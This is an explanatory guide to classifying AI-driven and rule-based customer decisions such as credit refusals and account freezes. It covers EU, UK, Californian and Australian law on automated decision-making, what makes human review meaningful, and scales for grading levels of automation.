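# Defining and documenting levels of automation and human oversight for AI-driven customer decisions

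## What automated customer decisions and human oversight are

A customer decision is an outcome that an organisation reaches about a particular customer, such as a refusal, a price, a credit limit or a suspended account. Banks, insurers, retailers and online platforms now use software to make many of these decisions, or to propose them for an employee to confirm. A fixed rule that rejects every refund request after thirty days automates a decision, as does a machine-learning model. *What is ADM?*, draft guidance that the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, updated in March 2026, covers both. Human oversight means the people, powers and procedures that an organisation uses to supervise such a system and correct its outputs.

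Anyone documenting these arrangements needs to know how much of each decision the system makes and what a person must or may still do. Both are harder to establish than they sound, even for an ordinary product like a credit card.

### From application to letter

A customer in Berlin applied for a credit card through a bank's online form. The bank's software combined the answers with data from outside sources, applied the bank's predefined criteria and rules, and refused the application without giving specific reasons, although the customer had a good credit score and a high income. The bank then declined to explain the refusal in terms the customer could follow, according to the city's English-language notice, *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*. Berlin's data protection authority fined the bank 300,000 euros for failing to explain the refusal, not for the refusal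 itself, and announced the fine in the press release *Computer sagt Nein* ("Computer says no") (BlnBDI, 2023).

A similar case followed two years later, when Hamburg's authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros after its software had refused card applications from several customers with good credit. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) records that those customers asked for reasons and did not get adequate ones. The fine would have been higher if the company had not worked hard to repair its process.

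Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, found that loan applicants could get an approval or a rejection within a few minutes (*When an algorithm decides on the loan*, 2023).

The lender begins by collecting data. *What is a credit score?*, Altmann's explainer for the German banking association, lists income, regular outgoings, other debts, the history of any account at the same bank, and a report from a credit agency such as Schufa. Software condenses some or all of this into a score, which Altmann describes as the probability, as a percentage, that the person will meet their financial obligations. BaFin named logistic regression as a typical technique. With this method, the software multiplies each characteristic by a weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts that total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Developers estimate the weights from past applications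 and their outcomes. Because the weights are visible, a lender using this method can work out how much each characteristic raised or lowered an applicant's score, so a refusal to explain the decision is harder to justify.

A lender needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) describes how lenders set one, in a chapter that the US bank regulator wrote for its examiners in 2007. Management decides what rate of loss it will tolerate and sets the cut-off score to match. Many banks also set score ranges in which the system automatically approves or declines, and they send some of the remaining cases to a person. The score or condition that sends a case to a person is the referral threshold.

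Rules can apply in addition to the score; a past bankruptcy, for example, may count separately. Experian's *What Happens After I Apply for a Credit Card?* notes that an issuer may turn down someone with an excellent score for recently opening several other cards, and that issuers may use their own scores alongside the familiar ones. Either practice could lead to a refusal like the one in Berlin, which came despite a good agency score.

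Finally, the lender puts the outcome into effect. In the technical documentation of Stripe, a US payments company, this stage is separate from the previous one. A platform that offers credit first records its decision, then either sets the customer's credit limit or sends a refusal notice with reasons.

So the route has four parts. A score estimates something about the customer. A recommendation attaches an outcome to the estimate, such as "decline", but doesn't settle it. A decision settles the outcome, and an act puts it into effect, for example by sending the letter or the card. The ICO illustrates part of this distinction with an insurer that uses drivers' social media posts to infer whether they drive safely. Working out the risk score is profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. Setting the premium from that score without meaningful human involvement is automated decision-making.

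The distinction matters because an organisation that misidentifies the decision will look for human involvement in the wrong place. An employee who checks the address on a refusal letter takes part in the act but has no influence on the decision. The distinction is less clear when a lender follows an outside agency's score almost mechanically, because the agency has arguably already made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

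### Who does what

Automating a step means having a system do it in place of a person. Organisations automate individual steps and rarely whole businesses, so one bank can have different levels of automation for different decisions. BaFin found that some German banks had fully automated their instalment loans. It found no full automation in building finance. Even where a bank sent out a decision within minutes, employees still had to verify the data and the value of the property. For corporate loans above a certain threshold, a second vote was mandatory and staff had to document their own assessment of the risk. A level of automation grades these differences for a particular decision, not for a bank's use of AI in lending as a whole.

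Under the EU's AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops and supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A lender that buys its scoring model is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both. BaFin found that some larger banks developed their own systems but that most institutions, or their associations, brought in outside firms. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the provider remains responsible for updates throughout the deployer's cycle of setting up, running and inspecting a system. A lender may therefore be running a different model from the one it tested, even if it has changed nothing itself.

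A reviewer is the person who assesses individual outputs or decisions. The EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, calls this person the operator in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) and expects them to have proper training and enough authority to overrule the system. An override occurs when a reviewer replaces the proposed outcome with another. The FDIC distinguishes low-side overrides, where the bank grants credit to an applicant who scores below the cut-off, from high-side overrides, where it refuses an applicant who scores above it. The FDIC also sorts overrides by their grounds: information that the score left out, a special policy for certain applications, or plain judgement.

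Oversight is wider than review. The credit manager who moves the cut-off score never opens an application, yet she affects thousands of them.

### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

Organisations commonly describe their safeguards by saying that there is a human in the loop, which conveys little more than that a person is somewhere near the decision. Baum and Laux observe that computer scientists use the phrase both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define such a human as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", but warn that this definition, which reflects how regulators tend to think, is misleading. They distinguish nine roles that the person might play. Correcting errors is part of one role, and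 the others include accountability, friction and "warm body" roles.

Baum and Laux propose to sort the arrangements by cause and effect. Their technical definitions come down to what happens to the customer if the person does nothing. If no outcome follows until the person acts, the arrangement is an approval gate, and Baum and Laux would reserve the phrase "human-in-the-loop" for this case. If the outcome takes effect unless somebody stops it, the person holds a veto, and Baum and Laux call that person "on the loop". A familiar scale of automation places these two arrangements at neighbouring levels, as though they differed only slightly in degree. Baum and Laux object that the person's role differs in kind. They seem right, because if the reviewer falls ill, every case at an approval gate is held up, while cases subject to a veto still go ahead.

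They also use "on the loop" for people who act at other times, such as an analyst who reads last week's logs or a manager who sets limits in advance on what the system may do. These people can improve future decisions, but they cannot help an applicant the system refused this morning.

The vocabulary is not settled, however. Baum and Laux describe an employee who can veto a particular refusal as "on the loop", but the same employee seems to be "in the loop" under Crootof and colleagues' definition. A record that uses either phrase alone will therefore mislead some readers. A record can avoid this problem by stating what happens if nobody acts.

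A compulsory sign-off is still a gate if the reviewer clicks "confirm" without reading, so a reviewer's position in the process does not show whether the review is effective. Meaningful human involvement requires that a competent person with authority to change the outcome assess the case before the decision takes effect. The EDPS gives the example of Polish job centres, where from 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that governed how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, which would have looked like a safeguard on paper, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited doing so.

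Reviewers with the time and permission to overrule a system may still defer to its answer, a tendency known as automation bias. The EDPS therefore suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and supervise it accordingly. This is practical advice rather than a reading of the law, but it is a sensible default for grading decisions because it helps organisations avoid crediting themselves with more human oversight than they have.

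### Why organisations classify their decisions

The most pressing reason is legal. Most of the duties associated with automated decisions apply only to significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. Many apply only if the decision is also solely automated, meaning taken without meaningful human involvement. The ICO advises organisations to consider these elements together, since a mistake about one easily leads to a mistake about another. An organisation that has never separated its decisions along these lines cannot tell which duties it has, so it must either guess or treat minor decisions, such as offering a discount code, as if they were as serious as mortgage decisions.

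Classification also settles who is responsible for what. The EDPS warns that blame after a failure tends to fall on the individual operating the system, while training, procedures and software design escape attention. It cites Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". If the organisation has already documented that the provider maintains the model, a named manager is responsible for the thresholds, and the reviewer may change outcomes but not thresholds, it can trace a wrong refusal to the part that failed. Without such a record, the reviewer named on the file is the obvious person to blame, even if she had only thirty seconds to decide and no access to the data.

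Reviewers' time is also scarce. The EDPS accepts that organisations with very large volumes often cannot check every automated decision as it happens, and may review a sample instead. But sampling catches errors only after they have affected customers, and may miss errors in cases outside the sample. The EDPS therefore recommends closer review of cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, which requires the organisation to identify those cases beforehand.

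### An invented lender

In an invented example, a credit card lender receives 20,000 applications a month. Its model approves 14,000, proposes to decline 4,000, and refers 2,000 to staff.

At one minute per application, staff would need about 333 hours a month to read all 20,000. They would need about 67 hours to read only the proposed declines and 33 to read only the referrals. In the time it takes to read every application for one minute, they could spend ten minutes on each referral. That may not be the better use of their time, because it isn't clear that the worst mistakes are among the referrals.

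The 4,000 proposed declines deserve the most suspicion, because "proposes" suggests that a person decides but can describe very different procedures. The lender might hold every refusal letter until an employee confirms it, which is an approval gate. It might send each letter the next morning unless an employee stops it, which is a veto. Under a veto, a refusal that nobody opens overnight takes effect without human assessment. Or the lender might send the letters at once and have someone read a sample on Friday, which would make the 4,000 declines solely automated decisions even if the process chart calls them proposals.

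The 14,000 approvals matter too, because each of those customers also received a credit limit. The FDIC notes that card issuers often set limits from a credit bureau score and income. A customer who needed 5,000 euros and received 500 may not feel approved. So one application can contain two or more customer decisions, with different levels of automation.

This is why the lender has to start by finding the decisions, including those that are part of another decision, like the limit. It can then grade each one by how much the system decides and what a person must or may do. The grade and what the customer stands to lose together determine how much oversight the decision needs. The lender can then design the review by settling who does it, what they see and how long they have. A lender that begins by hiring reviewers may well assign them to the 2,000 referrals while the 4,000 refusals go out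 unreviewed. Once the review is running, the lender tests it on cases where it already knows the right answer, since even a sound design can fail when reviewers are tired. It records the results in a decision register, along with each decision's level, oversight and owner, and updates the entry whenever somebody changes the model, the cut-off or the procedure.

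## Finding the decisions that the law treats as automated

A list of an organisation's automated decisions will have gaps if it is based only on the AI systems that the IT department says it runs, although this is the quickest way to make one. A software inventory lists products, while the law's duties apply to outcomes for particular people. One credit model may determine whether a customer is refused credit, how much they can borrow and what interest rate they pay. A tool listed under "security" may freeze an account, and a spreadsheet missing from the inventory may reject a claim.

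### Following the customer

Following a customer from the first advertisement to the closed account works better. Whoever builds the list notes each point where the customer gets something or fails to get it, pays a different price from somebody else, or has to wait. They then work backwards from each outcome, asking what the customer saw (a letter, a declined payment or nothing), which score, rule or employee settled it, and what would have happened if nobody had touched the case. Staff can often answer the last question even when they disagree about whether the process is "automated", and the answer distinguishes an approval gate from a veto.

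After the invented card lender approves an application, it may over the following years raise or cut the customer's limit, block a payment in a foreign shop, freeze the account after an unusual transfer, waive a late fee, pass a debt to collectors or close the account. An inventory of AI systems would probably include the application model but might well leave out these later decisions.

Fraud holds are easy to miss because the people who run them think of them as security, and their tool produces "alerts", which don't sound like decisions about anyone. But a hold can stop a customer's card from working on the day the rent is due. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance published in March by the UK regulator, the ICO, gives a bank account frozen on suspicion of fraud as an example of what can be a significant decision.

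People also overlook triage rankings because no customer receives a refusal. Suppose an insurer's software sorts new claims and staff open them from the top. If staff clear the whole queue every day, the order hardly matters. If 500 claims arrive each day and staff clear 400, the backlog grows by 100 a day, and the ranking determines whose claims end up in it. The insurer should list the ranking in both cases, but it has much effect on customers only when staff can't clear the queue.

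Bought-in scores may appear only in the purchasing ledger, because the organisation runs no model for its IT department to report. The law firm Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that the Australian regulator considers that organisations which procure, configure or rely on another company's program may still be within scope of the new rules described below. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* similarly advises UK businesses to act now to map the tools that make or support decisions about people, including those from third parties.

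The hardest decisions to find are those the customer never notices. When a score removes the "pay in instalments" button, the shopper doesn't know it was ever an option and so won't complain. Finding these decisions requires asking, at each stage of the customer journey, which customers never reach it and why.

Whoever builds the list can check it against records that other people made for other purposes, such as letter templates, closure codes in the case-management system, complaints and suppliers' invoices. Every refusal template should match an entry on the list. The totals should also add up. If the lender refers 2,000 applications a month to staff and staff record a decision on only 1,700, then an outcome that isn't on the list left the other 300 applicants without a card. Perhaps the system closes an application when the customer fails to upload a payslip within fourteen days.

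The list needs a separate entry for each outcome and each route to it, because a refusal made by an employee and one issued automatically may fall under different rules. Entries should stay on the list even if the law does not cover them. Otherwise nobody will notice when a change in the process or the law means that it does.

### The rule in the EU and the UK

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice read this right as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if the customer never objects.

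Under the exceptions in Article 22(2), an organisation may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Tighter conditions apply to special category data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin. A later section covers the customer's rights after a permitted decision, including the right to reach a human.

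Most of the argument about the contract exception is over whether the automated decision is "necessary". A lender could have employees decide 20,000 applications a month. That would be slow and expensive, but people did it for decades, so the automated decision may be unnecessary, and therefore unlawful without consent. The Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of today's board of EU data protection authorities, accepted in its guidelines on automated decisions that sheer volume could justify automated sifting. It gave the example of an employer with tens of thousands of job applications. Even so, a court may not accept the volume argument from a lender that relies on the contract exception.

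The European Commission tried to settle the matter in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under its wording, which appears in a recital of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a controller (the organisation responsible for the data) would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. The German outlet netzpolitik.org published the member states' February draft and reported in *Datenschutz-Reform* that the Council wanted to delete the change. In *The Digital Omnibus*, the campaign group EDRi likewise found the change "no longer present" in the first compromise text, and welcomed the removal.

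The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes amendments on pseudonymised data, scientific research, breach notification and other subjects, but doesn't mention any to Article 22. A negotiating position isn't law. A month later the Council was still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its own position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). So Article 22 remains unchanged, and an organisation shouldn't build a process on the Commission's proposed version.

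The UK went further than the Commission proposed to go. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* dates the change to 5 February 2026, notes that it isn't retroactive, and describes it as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Classification therefore mostly determines which safeguards a company owes in the UK, whereas in the EU it determines whether the company may automate the decision at all.

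Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect for the person. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22C requires the safeguards. Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement or as a similarly significant effect, so the legal status of a decision on the list could change even if the process behind it stays the same.

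Article 22B keeps two restrictions on solely automated significant decisions. A company may use special category data in such a decision only if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind it, or if a contract or legal ground applies and there is also a substantial public interest. The company also may not rely on a "recognised legitimate interest" to make the decision. The ICO describes this as a pre-approved purpose in the public interest, for which an organisation does not have to do the usual balancing against people's rights.

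That second restriction could affect a bank's fraud monitoring. Preventing crime is one of the pre-approved purposes, so the fraud team might naturally choose it as the legal basis. But if the system then freezes accounts without a person's involvement, the Act doesn't allow that basis for the decision. The bank would have to find another basis or involve a person before an account is frozen. This is a good reason to record the legal basis at the same time as the decision, while the fraud team is present.

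The UK statute doesn't define "meaningful", so its interpretation depends largely on the ICO's guidance, which is still a draft. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The list of guidance in development in the ICO's *Technology* gave "Winter 2026" as the date for the final version, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still called the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". Courts will also have to take into account a planned statutory code of practice, which Mondaq doesn't expect to take effect before 2027. The draft is only evidence of how the ICO reads the Act, though it is the best available.

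### Is it a decision?

The ICO defines "decision" broadly, as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what somebody does or engage a person's rights. But if a human sets a simple rule in advance and the system merely applies it, the human made the decision. In the draft's example, a business chooses which payment cards to accept, and the system that rejects other cards makes no decision. By contrast, a lettings platform's software does make a decision when it weighs a person's rental history, landlords' ratings, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", and then allows or prevents the lease. The difference is that this software evaluates the person.

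These two examples are clear, but many real rules are borderline. A refund system that rejects every request after thirty days resembles the payment cards. A lender's rule that rejects anyone with a past bankruptcy is harder to classify. A human wrote it and the system applies it without weighing anything, but it uses personal information to separate good risks from bad, much as the lettings platform does. A cut-off score is also a human-made rule. It would be absurd if management could make a credit model's refusals its own decisions by approving a cut-off of 620, and the ICO rules this out elsewhere in the draft, where it says that a human who only designs or builds the system isn't meaningfully involved in its decisions.

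EU guidance has no such exclusion. The Article 29 Working Party gave speeding fines based solely on speed-camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making, even though a speed limit is a fixed rule. A company with customers in both the UK and the EU would therefore be unwise to drop its fixed rules from the list because of a British draft. It makes sense to treat a rule as a decision whenever it uses facts about the customer to determine what that customer gets, and to apply the ICO's exclusion only to rules like the one about payment cards, which concern the card rather than the person.

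The law can treat a score as a decision even when the score doesn't formally settle the outcome. The Court of Justice ruled on this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from Schufa. She asked Schufa how it had scored her. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

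The Court rejected this and held that an agency that automatically calculates a person's probability of paying itself makes an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that probability when it establishes, carries out or ends a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. The Court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could give her none because it didn't know how Schufa had calculated the score.

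The ruling leaves open how strongly a particular lender draws on the score, which the lender can determine only from its own data. Suppose 1,000 applicants in a year fall below the level that the agency labels poor, and the lender approves 12 of them. The score has in effect settled 98.8% of those cases, even if the credit policy describes it as "one factor among many". If the lender approves 350, the argument that it draws strongly on the score is much weaker. There is no official percentage, but a lender that has never run the count can't tell how strongly it relies on the score.

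The same count is useful within a single company, such as one where a central team produces a risk grade and branch staff make the final decision. *SCHUFA* concerned two separate organisations, so it doesn't strictly cover this case, but sharing an employer with the people who calculated the grade doesn't give staff any more real freedom to depart from it. The judgment came after the UK had left the EU, so UK courts don't have to follow it, but they may take it into account.

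### Is it significant?

A decision has a legal effect if it affects a person's legal status or rights. The ICO lists tax liabilities, penalties, and access to a public service, benefit or licence. Most customer decisions can qualify only by having a "similarly significant" effect, meaning an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. The automatic refusal of an online credit application has such an effect, but a video service's recommendation of what to watch next is less likely to.

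The ICO's draft lists areas of life to check in doubtful cases. Several are relevant to companies with customers: financial circumstances, including creditworthiness, access to a bank account and the denial of insurance; access to housing and essential services; reputation, for example through a score that affects trust ratings; and choices, for example through dynamic pricing or discriminatory offers. The ICO sets no minimum sum of money, and it says only that a decision in one of these areas "may" have a significant effect. A two per cent discount, for example, affects a customer's finances but should not need a legal assessment.

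A decision may count as significant even when it gives customers what they asked for. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* contains two definitions of a significant decision. For the police and other law enforcement bodies, the decision must have an *adverse* legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. The definition for everybody else omits the word "adverse", as does Article 22 of the GDPR. An automatic approval that binds a customer to a loan may therefore count as significant, especially if the loan is too large for them to repay.

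The same decision can also be trivial for one customer and serious for another. An online supermarket may suspend accounts that claim too many refunds. Most customers will be annoyed and shop elsewhere, but a housebound customer in a village where no other shop delivers may struggle to get food. The supermarket probably doesn't know which customers are in that position. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can accurately separate the people who will suffer significant effects from those who won't.

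The ICO presumably doesn't mean this literally, since it excludes film recommendations. A literal reading would cover nearly every decision, because a company with five million customers can be fairly sure that any decision it repeats often enough will hurt somebody badly. A workable reading is to ask whether a foreseeable group of customers, such as children, people on very low incomes or people who depend on the service, would feel a serious effect. The supermarket can foresee housebound customers because it serves people at home. Protecting everyone may also be simpler than separating out the vulnerable customers, which would mean collecting data about their health and finances and then making another decision about each of them.

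### Did a person really take part?

For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO's draft requires that the person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

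The list isn't exhaustive. The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision they make about a person, and the organisation should record how they took part.

"Every time" rules out ad hoc spot checks, which the ICO explicitly says aren't sufficient because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. If an employee reads 200 of 4,000 refusals, at least 3,800 are solely automated. Many organisations would like to count a weekly sample as human oversight, but it has the same problem, though it may be a good way to find faults in a model.

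Timing can also disqualify the other 200, because the human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while a change is still possible. In one of the draft's examples, a bank automatically decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and nobody looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result. The ICO concludes that this decision lacks meaningful human involvement. The right to appeal to a human is a safeguard, but the decision is still automated. A decision is also still automated if an employee typed in the data and the system then decided.

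A process with a veto is therefore hard to classify as a whole, because legal status depends on the individual case. The process will usually produce some refusals that an employee opened and assessed properly before letting them stand, and some that went out unopened. Only the first kind involved a person in the decision. The organisation needs a log that distinguishes the two, and without one it should treat all the refusals as solely automated.

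Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision by the intelligence services counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human "to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an employee could have stopped a refusal but didn't, the refusal would seem not to count as entirely automated under that test. Banks and shops are subject to the stricter wording of Article 22A, which concerns actual human involvement, not the opportunity for it.

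The draft is less clear about how much the reviewer must do. In its example of a human decision, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this review as meaningful, although the manager apparently doesn't have to ask the employee why they were late. A process built on this example would have a fairly limited review, and a Dutch court has already looked closely at one such review.

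### Uber's drivers and the employers' applicants

Drivers took Uber to court after the company deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees on a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases, and the district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held instead that Uber hadn't shown the human part in the decisions to be much more than symbolic. The employees worked remotely from an office in Kraków, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before they lost their accounts.

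The burden of proof is as important as the result. Uber had a team, but it had to satisfy the court that the team's work made a real difference to these particular drivers, and it couldn't. An organisation that records only that a reviewer confirmed a case would have the same difficulty.

The Dutch data protection authority later investigated Uber's deactivations of drivers' accounts from 2018 to 2022, following complaints from 171 French drivers, and in 2026 it fined the company 824,990,000 euros. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) summarizes the findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. When Uber suspected fraud, or when customers' reviews were too low, its system automatically deactivated the driver's account temporarily, then permanently if the low reviews persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.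 The authority found that these were fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits, and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them.

Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed against the fine. The EDPB's summary doesn't include Uber's grounds for appeal, so it should be read as the authority's side of a live dispute, and the amount and some of the findings may change. The authority also objected to the *temporary* deactivations, which matters to anyone who runs fraud holds. A common reason for leaving such holds off the list is that they last only while the company investigates, but this authority evidently didn't accept that a measure escapes Article 22 because it is temporary.

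The reasoning about human involvement in these cases also applies to customers of a bank or a shop, even though Uber's drivers aren't its customers in the ordinary sense. Article 22 protects any person whose data an organisation processes, and it has no separate standard for workers. The process is also the same, in that software detects a suspicious pattern, an account stops working, and somebody in another country may or may not have looked at the case first.

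The analogy is weaker on significance. A driver who loses the account loses earnings, so a significant effect is easy to establish. A frozen current account can be just as serious, because it can stop the customer from receiving wages or paying rent, but a suspended account at a clothes shop usually isn't. A retailer can learn from the Uber cases how a court or regulator tests its reviewers, but it still has to work out whether its decision is significant.

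Organisations can also learn about customer decisions from recruitment. The ICO spoke to employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's key finding that many of those who automate recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions" as part of the process, and adds that employers don't realise they are making such decisions. A recruiter who interviews ten of 500 applicants may believe that she chooses the staff, although software has already rejected the other 490.

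The evidence is limited and doesn't show how common the mistake is among lenders or insurers. The Society for Computers & Law's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) puts the number of employers at just over 30, all of whom took part voluntarily, and "many" and "likely" aren't measurements. Still, employers who volunteer to discuss their hiring with a regulator are presumably not the most careless, and the mistake is easy to recognise in other settings. A bank that sends difficult applications to experienced staff and lets software refuse the rest is in the same position as the recruiter.

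The ICO has since maintained this position. *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the law firm Hunton's summary of the regulator's November report, notes that a decision can still fall under the rules despite some human involvement, and that reviewing an advertising campaign's results afterwards isn't enough for meaningful oversight.

### California and Australia

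California's privacy regulations have a similar effect but use a simpler test. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027.

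Even a well-trained reviewer would fail California's requirement to look at other relevant information if they saw only a score and two buttons. The ICO's draft similarly requires the reviewer to consider the data behind the decision, but the Californian wording is easier to check by looking at the reviewer's screen.

California defines a significant decision much more narrowly, as one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The definition has no catch-all for decisions with similar effects, so it excludes a suspended shopping account. It also excludes a refused insurance claim, unless the refusal amounts to denying one of the listed services. The underlying statute also exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of what a bank knows about its borrowers. A lender should establish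 how much of its data the statute still covers before it spends money on compliance.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, including some that a human makes with the help of a computer program. According to Holding Redlich, this duty applies when the organisation uses personal information and a computer program to make or inform a decision, the use of the program is "substantially and directly related" to making the decision, and the decision significantly affects the person's rights or interests. A program can be substantially related if it is a key factor in a human's decision, and directly related if it has a direct connection to the decision. Holding Redlich therefore warns businesses not to limit their review to fully automated decisions, and lists credit scoring, claims assessment,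 fraud detection and personalised pricing among the uses that may qualify.

So even when review by a competent, independent person takes a decision outside the British and Californian rules, the Australian rule may still apply. That rule only requires disclosure.

| | Which decisions are covered | Human role that takes a decision out | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effect | More than a token role | Prohibited unless a contract makes it necessary, law authorises it or the person explicitly consents |
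| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Legal or similarly significant effect | Meaningful involvement; on the ICO's draft, in every case and before the decision applies | Allowed with safeguards, subject to two restrictions |
| California | Lending and other financial services, housing, education, work, healthcare | Understanding the output, analysing it with other information, authority to change the decision | Notice, opt-out and access duties, with exceptions |
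| Australia | Significant effect on rights or interests | None, if the program remains a key factor | Disclosure in the privacy policy |

For an organisation that works in several of these jurisdictions, the practical approach is to list every decision that meets the broader Australian test, then mark those that also meet the stricter tests. Starting with the stricter tests would mean interviewing the same staff again later to find the decisions made by humans.

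### The lender's 20,000 applications

The invented lender's 14,000 monthly approvals are decisions, because the model evaluates each applicant. They are probably also significant, because each creates a credit agreement with a limit that may be far above or below what the customer can manage. No one reviews them. The lender therefore makes 14,000 solely automated significant decisions a month, not counting refusals, and in the EU it needs an exception for each. The contract exception is the obvious candidate, but the Omnibus has not yet removed the uncertainty about "necessary". Explicit consent is possible, but it must be freely given, which is doubtful if the applicant has no other way to get the card. In the UK the lender needs no exception, provided that it complies with Article 22B and has the safeguards in place.

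The 4,000 proposed declines are decisions and clearly significant, since refusing online credit is the standard example. If staff properly assess each case at an approval gate, none of them is solely automated. Under a veto, the lender has to count the cases that staff assessed. If staff opened and properly assessed 600, according to the log, the
other 3,400 are solely automated. If staff only read a sample afterwards, all 4,000 are solely automated. Together with the approvals, that makes 18,000 of the 20,000 applications, or 90%. A manager's statement to a regulator that "our people handle the difficult cases" would then be true only of the remaining 2,000.

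If the lender refuses almost everyone below a certain score from an outside agency, then under *SCHUFA* the agency has itself made an automated decision, even if the lender's employee opens every file. The lender should know this before it signs the contract for the score, because applicants will ask the lender for reasons that only the agency can give.

The system refers the remaining 2,000 applications to staff, who decide 1,700 of them. Those 1,700 may well be the safest part of the process, if the reviewers meet the five criteria. In Australia the lender would probably have to disclose even these, since the score is likely to be a key factor in what the staff decide. The system closed the other 300 because no payslip arrived within fourteen days. A human set that deadline, so under the ICO's draft the lender could argue that the system decided nothing. But these applicants didn't get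 credit and never reached the employee to whom the system had referred them. The lender would do better to treat these closures as solely automated refusals, or to have somebody look at each file before it closes.

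## Choosing a scale for the level of automation

Every customer decision on the list needs a grade, so that someone unfamiliar with the process can tell how much the system decides and how much it leaves to a person. A written description is enough for one decision, but forty descriptions are hard to sort or check for changes. Engineers have been grading automation since the 1970s, mostly in vehicles and aircraft, but their scales don't all measure the same thing.

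### The ten-level scale

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the best-known scale while reviewing how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. In the version that later authors reprint, it runs from full human control to full automation:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
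3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears about it.
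10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Up to level 4, it measures how far the computer narrows the person's options. Levels 5 and 6 concern what the person must do to allow or prevent an action. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ only in how much the person learns afterwards. Someone refused a credit card wouldn't notice whether the lender was at level 7 or level 10, but the difference should matter a great deal to the lender, because its staff can't correct refusals they never hear about.

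Papers number the levels differently. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) numbers the same ten-level model from 0 to 9 and adds a hypothetical level 10. A supplier's contract that promises "level 6 automation" should therefore define that level beside the number.

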